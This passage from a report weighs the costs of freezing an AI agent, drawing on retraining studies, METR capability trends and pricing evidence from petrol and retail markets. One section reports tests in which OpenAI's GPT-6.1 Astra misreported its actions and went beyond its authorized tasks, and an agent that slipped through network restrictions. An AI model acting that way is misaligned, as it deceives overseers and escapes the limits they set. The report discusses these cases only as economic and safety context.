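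The two general forecasting models in the title outperformed their competitors without any training on the heating data, whether or not the competitors were retrained. Language-model agents are more like these models than like the fraud detector, because they too can use current information without changing their weights. A frozen agent with good access to current data may therefore degrade more slowly than older kinds of software did.

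The best retraining schedule also depends on how suddenly conditions change. In *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026), retraining after every 100 batches brought only marginal improvements, while more frequent retraining helped the model respond much better to both sudden and gradual changes. In contrast, *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) describes earlier work on retail and other data in which changing a model's form less often kept accuracy similar or improved it, and used much less computing.

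A company can also wait for evidence of change before it retrains. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compared this approach with monthly retraining for models that forecast how much memory and processing power computers will need. Waiting halved the number of retrainings and made forecasts more accurate for half of the data series.

How often companies now retrain is weak evidence of how often retraining is worthwhile. *When to Retrain* (2026) notes that companies commonly retrain on a fixed schedule, partly because they have little evidence about when a more selective approach would do better.

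A fixed component can also stop working because the components around it adapt. *Breaking the Loop* (2026) describes an experiment at YouTube Music that gave songs a fixed ranking bonus during their first week after release. New releases appeared much more often for the first few days. But users did not click on many of the extra recommendations, and the parts of the system that kept learning pushed the songs back down. Within days, new releases appeared about as often as before, and the bonus had no significant effect on how much people engaged with them.

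This was co-adaptation inside one company's product, and the fixed rule lost its effect even though nobody was trying to exploit it. *Breaking the Loop* concludes that the more parts of a system keep learning, the more ways they have to undo a fixed rule. A firm that freezes one agent among many learning ones might face the same problem, but a bonus added to a ranking is much simpler than an agent.

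### Falling behind a rival that improves

Most of these studies compare an old model with a newer version trained for the same job. A frozen agent may also face a rival that can do work no earlier version could. METR, which evaluates AI models, measured the pace of this improvement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

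Suppose a developer freezes its agent's weights, tools and prompt when the agent and its best rival both have a time horizon of 27 hours. If the rival's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, after *t* months it will be 2^(*t*/3.6) times as long as the frozen agent's.

| Length of freeze | Frozen agent's time horizon | Rival's time horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 27 hours | 48 hours | 1.8 |
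| 6 months | 27 hours | 86 hours | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 27 hours | 272 hours | 10.1 |

After a year, the rival would complete half of the tasks that take a person almost seven working weeks, while the frozen agent would still have that success rate only on tasks that take a person about three and a half days.

Releasing agents less often sets a developer back much less than a long freeze does. Suppose one developer releases a new agent every six months and another every two months, and each release matches the best available model. On average, the slower developer's agent is three months out of date and the faster developer's is one month out of date. That two-month gap gives the faster developer's agent a time horizon about 1.5 times as long.

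The effect of a freeze also depends on the developer's starting position. A developer three months ahead of its rivals can freeze for three months before they catch up, provided they do not speed up in response, but one already behind has no such margin.

The calculation depends heavily on the doubling time. If it rose to 7.2 months, a year's freeze would leave a ratio of 3.2 instead of 10.1. A tenfold gap in time horizon also doesn't mean a tenfold gap in sales. A customer who uses an agent for ten-minute corrections may notice little difference, while one who wants it to build a whole program may switch at once.

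A developer can also compete on price. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, compares Cursor's later model, Composer 2.5, with its rivals. Cursor's agent scored 63 with this model on an index of coding ability, behind OpenAI's Codex at 65 and Anthropic's Claude Code at 67. But it averaged $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code at its most expensive setting. Some customers would presumably accept a slightly weaker agent at that price. A long freeze would make the gap in ability harder to offset with a lower price, especially if rivals' costs were also falling.

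Deployers that build agents on other companies' models can fall behind even faster. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that a smaller model might be best for a particular task, but an updated general model might overtake it a few days later. Another said that workarounds their team had built for a weak model later held back a stronger one. A deployer that ends a freeze may therefore have to rebuild parts of its system before it benefits from the new model.

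### Customers who prefer a fixed version

Changing a model can create a lot of work for the people who use it. *AI Assurance* (2026) explains that a business writes its prompts around how a particular model interprets them. A newer model may follow some instructions more strictly or apply safety rules more aggressively. One customer query may pass through separate model calls that check its safety, identify what the customer wants, rewrite the question, generate an answer and format it. The business has to retest every step when the model changes.

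Cursor's users would have to repeat their tests almost five times a day to cover every release. Builders of coding agents in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* described a similar problem. An update by the model's provider changed how their system performed, even though they had not changed their own code, prompts or tools.

Regulated businesses have a further reason to keep a model fixed. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) points out that insurers may find it hard to implement frequent model changes, and favours periodic retraining over continuous learning. It cites research showing that less frequent retraining preserved forecast accuracy and reduced costs. An insurer might therefore choose an agent that changes once a year over a slightly better one that changes every week.

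Some people prefer the version they have. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. So a newer model is not better for every user, but it is unclear from the protests how many customers would pay to keep an old one indefinitely.

Developers can meet customers' demand for stability without halting their own progress. Anthropic, for example, offers fixed snapshots of Claude, so a business can stay with a version it has tested while other customers move to the new one. The demand for stability is therefore a reason to let customers choose to keep a version, but a much weaker reason to withhold new versions from everyone.

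Even a customer can freeze a model only temporarily, because providers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general availability, according to *AI Assurance*. If METR's trend continues, the best models' time horizon would grow about 10-fold in 12 months and 32-fold in 18. A customer that keeps one version until it is retired gives up much new ability in exchange for predictable behaviour, which makes most sense when its tasks are narrow and the old model already does them well.

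### OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. In some tests, Astra did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do without checking first.

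OpenAI gave up a more capable product when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Astra had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. The persistence that would have made Astra more useful could therefore also have made it less safe.

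The decision held back one release but did not freeze OpenAI's development. The company planned to investigate the problems and keep refining the underlying model. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, roughly one to two months after the planned October launch. On METR's trend, the best models' time horizon grows by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 in that time. This is only a rough estimate of the possible gap, because it assumes that rivals kept to the trend and that GPT-6.1 Astra would have matched them.

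Neither Rai nor Digital Trends links the decision to lost customers or revenue, and both wrote too soon after it to measure such effects. The timing of a later change in OpenAI's sales would not be enough to show that the decision caused it, because prices, rivals' releases and OpenAI's other products also affect sales. Estimating the cost would require evidence that customers chose a competitor because Astra was unavailable.

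Around the same time, OpenAI also paused some of its development after an agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. It stopped the training run involved and temporarily halted all training, evaluation and other use of its most capable systems that involved tools. Digital Trends describes the pause as a response to OpenAI's own security failure and mentions no assurance that rivals would also stop.

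## Retail markets where one firm moves more slowly than its rivals

The disadvantage of moving slowly is easier to study in retail markets than at OpenAI. Shops display their prices, so economists can record them every hour and see which firm changes its price first. Where wholesale costs are public, economists can also calculate the margin on each sale. This makes retail pricing the best-measured real case of competition between firms whose systems run at different speeds.

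In these studies, speed means how often a firm's prices react, which can differ from how often the firm changes its pricing method. Brown and MacKay point out that firms typically update a pricing program less often than the program updates prices. In an Amazon case they mention, one bookseller set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the rival set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Neither rule changed, but every round of repricing raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost nearly $24 million. A frozen agent can likewise keep repricing, as the third section explained, so the evidence from slow retailers applies to a freeze only if the freeze also delays the firm's reactions.

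### Five online sellers of allergy drugs

Brown and MacKay recorded hourly prices for seven brands of allergy drugs at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They label the retailers A to E without revealing which is which. The table compares prices for identical products at the same moment.

| Retailer | How often it could change prices | Average price compared with A |
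|---|---|---|
| A | Within the hour | – |
| B | Within the hour | 6.6% higher |
| C | Once a day, early in the morning | 9.6% higher |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | 33% higher |

The two fast retailers seem to have followed the slow ones' prices. Brown and MacKay compared weeks in which D changed a product's price with weeks in which it could have but didn't. In the three days after a change by D, retailer A changed its price for that product 13% more often than usual, and B 34% more often. If all three had been responding to the same event, such as a jump in demand, A and B should have changed their prices first because they didn't have to wait for Sunday.

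The price gaps are weaker evidence because, with only five retailers, anything else that sets D and E apart, such as higher costs or more loyal customers, could explain why they charged more. To estimate the effect of pricing technology alone, Brown and MacKay fitted a version of their model to the retailers' prices and market shares, then simulated the same market with all five setting prices at the same time. They estimated that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, with especially large gains for the fastest retailers.

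A retailer may change prices slowly even if it has the software to go faster. Brown and MacKay note that frequent price changes can clash with a retailer's marketing or make its stock harder to manage. D and E may have had good reasons to stay slow, but the price data don't show whether they would have earned more by speeding up.

### The antitrust case that slowed one petrol retailer

In Melbourne, a legal settlement slowed one firm but not its rivals, which makes the effect easier to isolate. The city's five main petrol retailers, BP, Caltex, Coles, Woolworths and 7-Eleven, all subscribed to Informed Sources, a price-sharing service that drivers could not use. Each retailer sent the service the prices at all its stations every 15 or 30 minutes and could see the others' prices in return.

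In August 2014 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took Informed Sources and the five retailers to court. It alleged that the retailers used the service to propose price rises to one another and could punish any that did not follow. The parties settled in December 2015, and Coles left the service in April 2016. Coles had agreed to stay away from Informed Sources and similar services for five years, according to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026).

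Informed Sources responded by sending people to record the prices at about three-quarters of Coles' stations once a day. The other four retailers could still follow Coles' prices, while Coles no longer had a quick and complete view of theirs. Coles could still change its prices at any time, but it took longer to learn when a rival had undercut it.

The ACCC expected the settlement to increase competition, but Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) found in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that it reduced it. The ACCC had hired two of the paper's five authors for the case, and 7-Eleven had hired a third.

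Their method is an event study, which compares outcomes before and after a known date. Melbourne's petrol prices complicate the comparison because they move in cycles of several weeks. The retailers raise prices sharply, then undercut one another until almost no margin is left. Byrne and colleagues therefore divided each cycle into ten stages and compared each stage with the same stage in other cycles. In simplified form, they estimated

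margin at stage *k* = *β*ₖ + *γ*ₖ × *D* + adjustments

where the margin is the pump price minus the wholesale price, and *D* is 0 while Coles subscribed and 1 after it left. *β*ₖ is the usual margin at that stage with Coles on the service, and *γ*ₖ is the change after its exit. The adjustments account for differences between stations, days of the week and months, and for recent changes in wholesale prices. The data cover May 2015 to December 2017, and the estimates leave out March and April 2016, when the market was changing over.

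Averaged over the whole cycle, margins rose by 5.9 Australian cents a litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its four main rivals, increases of roughly half. Byrne and colleagues compare these increases with the 3.5 cents that the same retailers added in Perth between 2010 and 2015 by tacitly coordinating their prices.

| Margin in cents a litre | Coles before | Coles after | Main rivals before | Main rivals after |
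|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the cycle | 24 | 27 | 21 | 24 |
| Bottom of the cycle | 0 | 5.5 | 0 | 1.8 |

Coles also began to change its prices much less often. In the first tenth of a cycle, an average Coles station cut its price 1.7 times before the exit and only 0.5 times after it. Its cuts became larger. Its rivals cut as often as before, but in slightly smaller steps for most of the cycle.

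This event study had no unaffected city to compare with Melbourne, so its result could reflect some change other than the event. Prices changed in much the same way in Sydney, but Coles had left the service there too. Byrne and colleagues found no mergers, major cost shocks or large shifts in demand that could explain the result. A general rise in demand would also be unlikely to make Coles alone reprice less often.

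The dates do not quite match, because Coles' prices began to separate from its rivals' in March 2016, a month before its contract ended. Byrne and colleagues suggest that Coles may have lost access to the data before it had to stop supplying its own, but they do not know the terms of the contract.

### Customers lost, profit kept

Coles' higher prices seem to have driven many customers away. In an industry survey, the share of Melbourne respondents who named Coles as their usual petrol retailer fell from 44.4% in 2015 to 29.7% in 2017.

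Byrne and colleagues then estimated profits. A station's profit on a given day is

*Q* × *s* × (*p* − *c*)

where *Q* is the amount of petrol sold in the city, *s* is the station's share of it, *p* is its price and *c* is the wholesale cost. They estimated *Q* from government fuel statistics. For *s*, they used a model of how drivers choose among the stations near their routes, and fitted it to the survey.

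| Retailer | Survey share, 2015 | Survey share, 2017 | Daily profit before | Daily profit after | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coles | 44.4% | 29.7% | $153,690 | $159,920 | 4% |
| BP | 11.7% | 13.3% | $44,360 | $66,780 | 51% |
| Caltex | 15.0% | 14.5% | $41,880 | $64,560 | 54% |
| Woolworths | 18.3% | 21.2% | $56,140 | $77,690 | 38% |
| 7-Eleven | 3.9% | 7.9% | $13,960 | $20,780 | 49% |
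| Small chains and independents | 6.7% | 13.3% | $13,210 | $23,420 | 77% |

Coles kept its profit because its sales-weighted margin per litre rose by 51%, which almost exactly offset the loss of a third of its customers. Its rivals' margins also rose, and most of them gained customers. Petrol sellers together earned about $90,000 a day more than before, and Coles received only 7% of the increase.

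The 4% estimate is very uncertain because only 180 people in Melbourne answered the survey in 2015 and 165 in 2017. A standard 95% interval for the fall in Coles' share runs from about 5 to 25 percentage points. At the same margins, Coles' profit would have risen by about a third at the low end of that range and fallen by about a third at the high end. The loss of customers appears to have been real and lasting, since Coles' share was 28.8% in the 2019 survey.

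These figures come from the working paper. The journal version, *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* by Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), also finds softer competition, higher margins and substantially higher profits. The University of Liverpool, where de Roos works, gives the same figures for margins, market shares and profits in an account published after the journal article.

The slowed firm survived and probably lost little, if anything. Its customers and its rivals' customers paid more. Byrne and colleagues estimate the extra profit at about $33 million a year, or $24 for each Melbourne household with a car. The models of price commitment in the third section predict this outcome.

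Coles also had advantages that a firm considering freezing its agent might lack. It was the city's most popular petrol retailer, and its discount of 4 cents a litre for supermarket customers gave many drivers a reason to stay. The settlement also made its position public and hard to reverse. Rivals could see Coles' prices every day and knew that Coles could not easily see theirs, so they had reason to expect it to hold its price. They would not have that reason if a firm quietly slowed its own agent.

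No retailer had left the service voluntarily, and Byrne and colleagues suggest this was because each would have preferred a rival to leave. In their simple two-firm model, the firm that keeps its quick access gains four and a half times as much as the one that gives it up. The firm that gives it up also gains little when customers switch easily between sellers, as petrol buyers do. Even in a market where a firm can afford to slow down alone, it may therefore wait for a rival to do so instead.

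### Why coordination survived the removal of one firm

The ACCC had hoped the settlement would disrupt the joint price rises that begin each cycle, but the rises continued as before. *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2024) explains why with a model of who raises prices first.

At the bottom of the cycle, every retailer would earn more if they all raised their prices, but the first to do so loses customers until the others follow. Suppose each retailer earns 0 a day while all prices are low. A retailer that raises its price alone earns −3, and one that keeps its price low after another has raised its own earns 1. Once all have raised their prices, each earns 3.

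If all the retailers can see one another's prices, any of them can start the price increases. The last low-price retailer will follow the others because its payoff is 3 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. The retailer that moves just before it can count on this, and so can each earlier one. Byrne and colleagues compare the process to falling dominoes. Prices can still rise if one retailer can't see the others' prices, because that retailer can raise its price first and rely on the others to notice.

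Coles appears to have taken on this role. While it subscribed to the service, 19% of its stations raised their prices the day before the market peak and 58% on the day of the peak. After it left, 41% raised them the day before and 22% on the day. Its rivals' timing hardly changed. Prices took an average of 5.57 days to climb from the bottom of the cycle to the top before Coles left, and 5.60 days afterwards.

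Removing two retailers could have had a different effect, provided that neither could see the other's prices. Each would then have to decide whether to raise its price without knowing what the other would do. If it thinks the other is equally likely to raise or wait, raising brings either 3 or −3, an average of 0. Waiting brings either 1 or 0, an average of 0.5. Both therefore wait, and prices stay low. In general, this happens when

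baseline profit − leader's profit > profit once all have raised − follower's profit

The left side is what a retailer loses by leading alone (3 in the example), and the right side is what it loses by waiting when the other raises its price (2 in the example). If a lone leader earned −1 instead of −3, the left side would be 1 and both would raise their prices. Byrne and colleagues prove that adding retailers with full information does not change the result, because those retailers wait for the two that can't see each other.

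Nobody has tested the removal of two firms in practice. Even when leading is expensive, both retailers could raise their prices at the same time if each were confident that the other would. The prediction assumes that they choose the safer option instead. It also assumes that nobody passes price information between them, but Informed Sources found a way around the settlement as soon as Coles left.

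A regulator that slowed one seller's pricing agent could similarly turn that seller into a price leader. Slowing two sellers' agents might break up the price rises, but only if it stopped them from detecting each other's moves, which freezing only their weights would not do.

### Daily prices and years of learning

The people who set Melbourne's petrol prices also learned from one another, though much more slowly than the daily price changes. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports on a separate study of the city from 2007 to 2013, which Byrne presented at a workshop. Revenue management staff, not automated systems, set prices in those years. They took about five years, including repeated price wars, to move from a fixed weekly cycle to the pattern that Coles later led.

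Much of the conflict was over Woolworths' delay in raising prices. Coles and BP raised theirs first, and Woolworths followed some hours later, winning extra customers in the meantime. When the delay grew too long, the price leaders let the price cycle collapse, and in one case prices stayed below wholesale cost for four weeks. Moving late was therefore profitable when prices were rising, until rivals retaliated.

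In this case people were adapting to each other, and removing Coles from the service did not stop any of them from learning. Coles' managers could still study the market and change their strategy. Freezing an agent's weights, memory and prompt would do almost the reverse, because the agent could still react but could no longer learn. The Melbourne case therefore gives a good estimate of the cost of slow reactions in that market, but it can't be used to estimate the cost of slow learning.

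### German stations with pricing algorithms

A study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues bears more directly on how pricing algorithms affect each other. According to Brown and MacKay's summary, margins in local markets with two competitors rose when both had adopted algorithmic pricing, but did not detectably change when only one had. Brown and MacKay think the algorithms may have learned to collude, or that each firm's commitment to an automatic rule may have softened competition. The study predates Germany's noon rule of 2026, which slowed pricing at every station at once.

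The German result is hard to reconcile with the Melbourne one if any difference in speed is enough to raise prices. One possible explanation is that a German station without an algorithm could still watch its single local rival's prices, whereas Coles could no longer watch prices at hundreds of stations across a city. Melbourne's retailers also had years of experience coordinating their prices.

If high margins depend on both stations using active algorithms, a station that switched its own off might lower margins for both. Drivers would benefit at the station's expense. But Assad and colleagues studied stations that adopted algorithms, not stations that gave them up or froze them. Freezing an algorithm, rather than switching it off, might preserve the high margins it had helped create.

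### Markets won by quality

The slow firms in these studies sold much the same products as the fast ones. Coles' petrol did not get worse when Coles lost its price data, and an allergy tablet is the same at every retailer. A coding assistant that stops improving becomes worse relative to its rivals, so these findings don't carry over directly to freezing one.

The first is how rivals respond. When prices are strategic complements, a slow seller's high price encourages its rivals to raise theirs, but rivals of a firm that freezes its assistant have no comparable reason to make their own assistants worse. They might invest less because they have less to beat, or invest more to win over that firm's customers. The petrol data can't show which is more likely.

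A developer would also find it harder than Coles did to make up for lost customers. Coles lost a third of its customers but earned 51% more on each litre. A developer that lost a third of its customers would need to raise its margin on the rest by half to keep the same profit, which is hard to do with a product that has fallen behind. Cutting its price to keep customers would reduce what it earned from each of them.

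Coles could also have reversed course within a day by lowering its prices. A developer that ends a freeze still has to train, test and release a new version, and by then some customers may have rebuilt their work around a rival's agent. But customers may take months to notice that another assistant has become better, whereas they notice a price on a roadside sign at once. A developer could therefore lose few customers during a short freeze, even in a market where a long one would ruin it.

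The Melbourne result applies much better to a retailer that slows down its pricing agent than to the developer that sold the agent. The retailer can still offer the same petrol or tablets as its rivals, but the developer's product is the agent itself.

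## Fuel and financial markets where everyone was slowed by rule

The Melbourne settlement slowed only one petrol retailer. Governments and exchanges have also made rules that slow every firm in a market, so that no firm falls behind by complying. The best-studied rules govern when petrol stations may change their prices and how exchanges handle orders that arrive within a fraction of a second of each other. These rules slow what firms do but don't stop them from learning, so they are only indirect evidence about freezing an agent's weights or memory. They are good evidence on whether a shared limit ends the pressure to be fast, and on who gains when it does.

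### Germany's noon rule

In early 2026, German petrol stations were changing their prices more than 20 times a day, with seven or eight cycles of rises and cuts. Drivers complained that app prices were out of date by the time they reached the station. When the Iran war pushed up oil prices, the governing parties proposed a limit. Under the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (2026), a station may raise its prices only once a day, at 12:00, but may cut them at any time. Violations carry fines of up to €100,000. The law took effect on 1 April 2026.

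The bill's drafters expected stronger competition and some downward pressure on prices. Haucap, a Düsseldorf economist who gave evidence to the Bundestag, thought the rule could make prices easier to compare but said it was unclear whether it would lower them in the long run.

He then helped to measure the effect. Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, a study by the ZEW research institute and the University of Düsseldorf, used price reports from about 15,000 stations between 18 March and 15 April. They defined a station's margin as its price without taxes, minus the wholesale price in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp averaged over three days. In simplified form, they estimated

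margin = station's usual level + *β*₁ × *Post* + *β*₂ × *Trend* + *β*₃ × (*Post* × *Trend*) + adjustments

where *Post* is 0 before the rule and 1 after it, and *Trend* counts the days. *β*₁ is the jump in margins when the rule began, and *β*₃ is any change in their direction afterwards. The adjustments account for weekdays and holidays. The table gives the estimated jump in cents a litre. The 95% intervals follow from the standard errors in the version with all the adjustments.

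| | Petrol | Diesel |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated jump, across three versions | 5.7 to 6.4 | 2.3 to 3.1 |
| 95% interval | 3.2 to 8.3 | −2.6 to 7.3 |

The diesel estimate is not statistically significant, but its interval includes an increase as large as petrol's. Diesel margins had swung by up to 20 cents in the two weeks before the rule, which makes any effect hard to detect. Petrol margins had stayed within about 2 cents of their usual level.

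The petrol effect peaked at about 8 cents in the first week and then settled just below 6. Jung and colleagues suggest that demand over Easter, which fell in that week, may have inflated the peak.

The rule applied to every station in Germany from the same day, so Jung and colleagues had no unaffected stations for comparison. Their estimate therefore assumes that margins would otherwise have continued on their earlier path, which is a strong assumption a month after the start of a war that had disrupted the oil market. They call their results preliminary.

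The economy ministry's spokesman, quoted in RTÉ's *German petrol price control law has backfired*, raised a different objection, that the study plots prices but not how much fuel drivers bought at each one. This is a fair point, because the rule cut daily price cycles to one and made the cheap hours easy to find. If enough drivers moved their purchases to the late morning, they could have paid less on average even while the average posted price rose.

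But the drivers would have had to change their habits. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (Denter, 2026) compared petrol prices in Berlin in the two weeks before and after the reform. The average price was higher afterwards at every hour of the day, although crude oil was about a cent cheaper, so drivers who kept filling up at the same hour probably paid more.

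### Later evidence from Germany

By the summer, fuel prices followed a settled daily pattern. *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), a report from Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, describes an average jump of 7.3% at noon, almost 80% of which had disappeared by 18:00. Prices were lowest just before the next noon. Stations now changed prices about eight times a day, though a government answer to the Bundestag puts the figure at six or seven.

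Prices changed less often but swung more widely. According to dpa's *Germany sees record swings in fuel prices under new rules* (2026), the motoring association ADAC found that the average gap between the day's highest and lowest price reached a record 14.6 cents for E10 petrol and 18.4 cents for diesel. Someone filling a 50-litre tank with petrol could save €7.30 by buying at the cheapest time instead of the most expensive, but a driver who runs low at lunchtime on a long journey may not be able to wait.

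The Bundeskartellamt also estimated stations' gross margins during a temporary fuel tax cut in May and June. Margins were higher than in the first quarter by 1.9 cents a litre for E5 petrol and 3.3 cents for diesel. The petrol increase is well below the 6 cents that Jung and colleagues measured, and diesel now had the larger increase. But the tax cut and the noon rule were both in force, and the first quarter included two months of peace, so the comparison can't show how much of the original effect remained.

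Many stations broke the rule at first. ZDFheute's *Kartellamt* describes an analysis by the broadcaster SWR that counted about 60,000 suspected illegal increases in three weeks, at some 3,800 stations, roughly a quarter of the total. Most cases involved a single increase at the wrong time. Some were technical errors, but one station regularly raised its prices at 10:30. The federal states were responsible for fines, and only a few had told the Bundeskartellamt which authority would handle them. The violations occurred even though stations must report every price change to a public database within five minutes.

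The rule has few supporters left. In a survey described in dpa-AFX's *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026), about two-thirds of independent stations wanted to abolish it, even though Jung and colleagues had found that petrol margins rose by 0.8 cents more at small brands than at large chains. One reason may be that some owners have to press the price button themselves at exactly noon. Rhein-Zeitung's *Spritpreise* reports that some stations changed their opening hours because they could no longer earn such large margins at night. In September, Schleswig-Holstein asked the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, to back abolition. The Bundestag's *Forderungen nach Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that most participants at an economy ministry roundtable also wanted the rule abolished. The ministry's evaluation is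 not due until the law has been in force for a year.

*Bundesregierung beschließt Spritpreisdeckel* (Hansen, 2026) reports that the cabinet has backed a second rule, a cap on fuel prices linked to wholesale prices from January 2027. Tomaso Duso, who chairs Germany's Monopolies Commission, expects the cap to mainly lower the price peak after noon. Stations could respond by cutting their prices less during the rest of the day.

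### Why stations start high when they can only cut

Denter's model explains one way the noon rule can raise prices. A single station sells fuel in two periods. It observes demand before setting each price, but its second price can't be higher than its first. The station can therefore lower a first price that turns out to be too high, but it can't raise one that is too low until the next day.

Suppose the station has no costs and sells *d* − *p* litres at price *p*, where *d* is 2 when demand is low and 4 when it is high. Without the rule, it charges 1 in a low-demand period and 2 in a high-demand one. Now suppose the day starts with low demand, and the chance of high demand in the second period is 60%. Under the rule, the station's best first price is

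(1 + 0.6 × 2) / 1.6 = 1.375

The seller starts with a higher price than it would like, and if demand then rises, it has to keep charging 1.375 when it would prefer 2. The average price over the two periods is 1.30 with or without the rule. Customers gain overall because they pay less when they most want fuel.

If high demand is 8 instead of 4, the station's preferred high-demand price rises to 4. The station then charges 4 from the start to keep that option open, and the average price after a slow start rises from 1.90 to 3.40, which leaves customers worse off.

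This second case depends on an unrealistic condition. When demand is low, nobody in the example will pay more than 2, so a station charging 4 sells nothing in the first period. In Denter's model, the average price rises only under this extreme condition, but real stations do sell fuel after noon. The model also has no competitors. The model is better evidence that stations have a reason to build a safety margin into the noon price than that this margin accounts for the 6 cents.

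Stations seem to plan around the restriction. When the temporary tax cut ended at midnight on 30 June, they could not raise their prices until noon. The average petrol price rose by 9.6 cents between 30 June and 1 July, but by 16.9 cents between 28 June and 1 July. The Bundeskartellamt takes this as a sign that stations had brought part of the increase forward.

Competition may add another reason for high noon prices. In the Melbourne example, the first retailer to raise its price lost customers until the others followed. In Germany, a station that raises its price at noon can cut it again within minutes if its neighbours don't follow, but a station that stays low while its neighbours go up has to wait a full day to join them. The rule therefore makes leading a price rise less risky than missing one, and it gives every station the same moment to act. Jung and colleagues did not test this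 explanation, but they warn that more predictable pricing could make tacit coordination easier.

### Austria and Western Australia

Germany copied its rule from Austria, which has allowed price increases only at noon since 2011, and the Austrian evidence is mixed. Denter's review cites a theoretical paper by Obradovits and a laboratory experiment by Haucap and Müller, which both suggest that the rule can harm customers. It also cites a study by Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert, which compared Austria with a weighted combination of other countries and found that prices fell, especially for petrol. According to the German consumer federation vzbv, a 2021 evaluation showed a short-term effect.

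Austria also publishes prices only for the cheaper half of stations, so a station has to keep its price down to appear in the apps, whereas Germany publishes every price. Wolters Kluwer's *Fuel Markets in Crisis* (2026) notes that the Austrian evidence points to limited effects when a country adopts the timing rule without restricting which prices drivers see, as Germany did.

Western Australia restricts fuel price cuts as well as increases. Since 2001, its FuelWatch scheme has required stations to report the next day's price by 2 pm and hold it for 24 hours from 6 am. Stations therefore set their prices without knowing what their rivals will charge the next day, and a station that raises its price alone must keep the higher price for the full 24 hours.

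Wang (2009), in *(Mixed) Strategy in Oligopoly Pricing*, studied petrol stations in Perth before and after the scheme began. Price cycles continued, but it became harder to predict which firm would raise prices first, a pattern consistent with firms choosing at random whether to lead. One would expect this when leading is costly and no firm can see whether the others will follow.

Australia's competition authority estimated in 2007 that petrol margins in Perth had fallen by about 1.9 cents a litre relative to eastern cities. Critics argued that other changes, such as supermarkets starting to sell petrol, could explain the difference.

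Any early benefit did not last. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) uses 15 years of Perth petrol prices to trace how retailers came to coordinate price rises over about three years. BP, the largest retailer, began to lead price rises on a regular weekday and tested whether its rivals would follow. They learned to do so, and margins rose. The public price reports that helped drivers find cheap petrol also gave retailers a complete record of one another's prices.

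| Rule | When stations may raise prices | When stations may cut prices | What happened to prices or margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, from 2026 | Noon | Any time | Petrol margins rose by about 6 cents in the first two weeks |
| Austria, from 2011 | Noon | Any time | Studies disagree, and one finds lower petrol prices |
| Western Australia, from 2001 | Once a day | Once a day | Margins may have fallen at first, but rose once retailers learned to coordinate |

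The Perth retailers could change their prices only once a day and still taught each other a new pricing pattern. The limit made this take years but did not prevent it. An AI agent that can test thousands of strategies in simulation between price changes might need far fewer real days than BP's managers did.

### The race to trade first

Competition on stock exchanges is more purely about speed than competition between petrol stations, because a lead of a millionth of a second can decide who profits. Most exchanges match orders continuously, with a computer processing buy, sell and cancel messages one at a time in the order they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that this design makes a speed race inevitable, even when every firm learns the news at the same moment.

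In a hypothetical example, a share is worth $100 and ten trading firms are equally fast. One of them, the market maker, offers to buy the share at $99.95 or sell it at $100.05. Public news then raises the share's value to $100.20. The market maker tries to cancel its offer to sell, while the other nine firms try to buy at the outdated price of $100.05, which is known as sniping. Because all the firms are equally fast, the market maker's message arrives first only one time in ten. The other nine times, the market maker loses 15 cents on each share.

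The market maker has to recover its losses to snipers from ordinary investors, who buy at 5 cents above the share's value and sell at 5 cents below it. If three investors trade for every such piece of news, the market maker earns 15 cents from them and loses an average of 13.5 cents to snipers, which leaves 1.5 cents. Each sniper wins 15 cents one time in ten, which also averages 1.5 cents, so no firm gains by switching roles. Together, the ten firms earn the 15 cents that the investors pay.

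A firm that becomes slightly faster than the others wins every race until they catch up. All ten firms therefore buy faster equipment, and each again wins one race in ten. This is the same trap as in the zero-sum games of the second section, and here the investors pay for the equipment. Budish and colleagues mention a $300 million cable between New York and Chicago that cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

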